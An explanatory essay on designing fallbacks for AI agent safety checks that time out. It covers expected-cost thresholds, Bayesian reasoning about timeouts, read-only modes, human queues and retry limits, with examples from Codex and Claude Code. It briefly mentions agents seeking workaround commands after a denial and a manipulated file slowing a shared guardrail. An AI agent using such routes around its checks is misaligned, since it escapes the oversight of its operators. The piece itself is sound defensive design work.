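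Refusing a single action can work well if the agent has other ways to do the job. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, the agent found an acceptable solution in more than half of the cases where an automatic reviewer denied its request. That figure may not apply to timeouts, because the agent doesn't get the reason that comes with a denial and helps it choose a safer action.

The message to the agent should therefore distinguish a timeout from a denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a denied agent is told not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The billing agent might abandon a necessary repair if it received an ordinary denial after a timeout, but if it received only a technical error, it might look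 for another command that does the same thing.

Fixed rules are the fastest fallback, but they should allow less than the check they replace. Otherwise, an action the reasoning check would have blocked might pass because the check timed out. For the billing agent, the rules could allow edits to the private copy of the code and refuse everything else. Claude Code has a similar arrangement in a separate mode, dontAsk, which Anthropic recommends for automated pipelines. In this mode, Claude Code refuses nearly every call that would otherwise need a person's approval and runs only what the user's rules or its built-in rules permit, so the session never waits for an answer.

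Read-only access lets the agent keep investigating. When auto mode's classifier stays unavailable, Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. An instruction to the agent isn't enough to enforce this limit. Codex can enforce it with a read-only sandbox mode, which is one of the modes OpenAI allows its own staff to use. The billing agent could use the time to read logs and find the cause of the fault. But a request to an outside website can carry private data in its address, so read-only access should cover local files and exclude the open internet.

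A person can judge cases that no rule covers, but the wait is long and people often approve too readily. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they received. A queue that holds only timed-out actions would be short. If 0.5% of checks time out, the billing agent sends a person one action every five runs. The facts can also change while an action waits, so the system should verify them again before running the action.

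The person may never answer, so the queue needs its own time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. Claude Code used to continue on the default model if a user connected from another device didn't respond within 60 seconds to a prompt about paying for extra usage. It can now end the turn instead and wait for the user to send another message. Ending the turn is also the better rule when a request to delete something goes unanswered, because nobody has agreed to the deletion.

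### Weighing harm against lost work

A simple rule helps choose between allowing and refusing when there is no verdict. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the cost of the harm and D the cost of refusing a harmless action. Allowing the action costs pH on average. Refusing it costs (1 − p)D, since a refusal costs something only if the action was harmless. The operator should allow the action if:

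pH < (1 − p)D

This is the same as allowing it when p is below D/(H + D). If H is 50 times D, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The threshold depends heavily on the action. Suppose D is 1 and 0.1% of actions are harmful. A bad edit to the private copy of the code might have an H of 0.5, which puts the threshold at 67%, so the operator should allow the edit even if the check gives no answer. Deleting the old records might have an H of 5,000, which puts the threshold at 0.02%, so the agent should never delete them without a verdict. A single default for all the billing agent's actions would be wrong for some of them.

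The options between allowing and refusing an action change D. If the agent can easily plan another action after a refusal, D is small. With H = 50 and p = 0.1%, the expected loss from allowing the action is 0.05, so refusing is better once replanning brings D below about 0.05.

The rule has limits. It treats a refusal as harmless whenever the action was harmful, and it treats each action separately. During an outage, the total loss from 1,000 refusals may be much more than 1,000 times D, because the whole company's work stops at once. H is also hard to estimate for rare disasters. The rule is still useful because the operator has to state how much damage a mistake would do, which a single switch marked "open" or "closed" doesn't require.

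### A timeout as evidence

The value of p should take the timeout into account. If harmful actions time out more often than harmless ones, a missing verdict makes harm more likely. Suppose 0.1% of actions are harmful, 20% of harmful actions time out and 0.5% of harmless ones do. Bayes' rule gives the chance of harm after a timeout:

p = (0.001 × 0.20) / (0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 3.85%

With H = 50 and D = 1, this reverses the decision.

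| | Chance of harm, p | Average cost of allowing, pH | Average cost of refusing, (1 − p)D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | allow |
| After a timeout | 3.85% | 1.92 | 0.96 | refuse |

The risk of failing open depends on how common harm is among actions whose checks time out, so an operator can't justify failing open just because harmful actions are rare overall.

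These figures are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real rates. The timeout rate for harmless actions is easier to measure, because nearly all ordinary actions are harmless. TrueFoundry's audit setting, which logs verdicts without blocking anything, could collect this data. Measuring the rate for harmful actions requires a test set, and a small one leaves the estimate very uncertain. If 10 of 50 harmful test actions timed out, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. At 10%, allowing and refusing would be almost equally good choices in this example, because refusing becomes better only when harmful actions are about 20 times as likely to time out as harmless ones.

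The cause of the timeout matters too. If the network is down, every check times out whether or not the action is harmful, so p stays at 0.1%. Heavy load has a similar effect. If a busy machine causes an extra 10% of checks to time out at random, the timeout rates become 28% for harmful actions and about 10.5% for harmless ones, and p after a timeout is only 0.27%. With the same H and D, allowing the action is again the better choice.

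An operator can use this only if the system records why each check failed. For some failures of auto mode's classifier, the error message names a category such as "overloaded", "timed out" or "connection failed". A reasonable policy would treat a check that exhausted its token budget as suspicious and a failed connection as neutral. An overload may not be random, though, since one manipulated file can slow a shared guardrail for every agent that uses it. For actions with a high H, refusing is safer whether the failure looks suspicious or neutral.

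### Retries and repeated refusals

Retrying the check is often the right response to a brief failure, and the retry itself is safe because a check changes nothing outside the guardrail. Retrying an action is riskier. If a model's response breaks off after a complete tool call, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps that call instead of resending the request, because resending could run the same call twice.

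However, retries add load when the guardrail has the least capacity to spare. Suppose the guardrail's machine is normally busy 55% of the time and a short slowdown makes every check time out. If each agent retries twice and the abandoned checks keep running, the machine has three times the work, or 165% of its capacity. The queue then grows, more checks time out, and the overload can continue after its cause has gone. Agents reduce the load somewhat by sending fewer new checks while they wait for verdicts, but the operator should also cancel a check as soon as the agent stops waiting for it.

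Spacing out the retries reduces the load. Claude Code retries many failed model requests up to ten times with exponential backoff, so each wait is longer than the last by a constant factor. If the first wait were 1 second and each wait after that were double the previous one, ten retries would be spread over 17 minutes. That gives a service time to recover, but it's far too long for a blocking check in a 160-second run. One or two retries would suit the billing agent better.

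Some failures will recur however long the agent waits. If a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, the same text will trigger the filter again. In that case, Claude Code tells the agent to continue with other tasks and not retry.

Each refusal also creates more work, because it leads the agent to generate another action that needs its own check. If the guardrail is down and the billing agent keeps trying new actions, each attempt takes 3 seconds to generate and 10 seconds to time out, and this could continue indefinitely. Claude Code's server-side review once allowed such loops because it denied each unreviewed action immediately and never stopped the turn. It now waits before returning some of these denials and stops the turn after ten responses in a row with no verdict.

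A limit on consecutive failures works because long runs of failures are very unlikely to happen by chance. If each harmless check has an independent 0.5% chance of timing out, three in a row will time out once in 8 million sequences. Three consecutive timeouts therefore almost certainly have a common cause, such as an outage or a file that affects every check. A limit of three would stop the billing agent after 39 seconds, and a limit of ten would stop it after 130 seconds. The higher limit gives a brief outage time to pass, but it sends more checks to a service that may be down.

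Counting only consecutive failures misses an agent whose requests are alternately denied and approved. Codex therefore interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's description of the current version. If every second request were denied, the agent would never reach the first limit but would reach the second within 20 reviews. Missing verdicts need their own count, because repeated denials suggest a problem with the agent's plan, while repeated timeouts usually suggest a problem with the check. Auto mode keeps its limit of ten missing verdicts separate from the counts of blocked actions that return control to the user.

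Limits for each agent don't fully protect a shared guardrail. If 200 agents each stop sending checks after ten failures, they still send 2,000 checks to a service that is down. With a shared failure counter, the system could stop all checks after the first ten or so failures, then send one test check every minute and resume normal checking when a verdict comes back. In the meantime, the agents could read local files and edit their private copies of the code, while deletions, database changes, new releases and customer emails wait.
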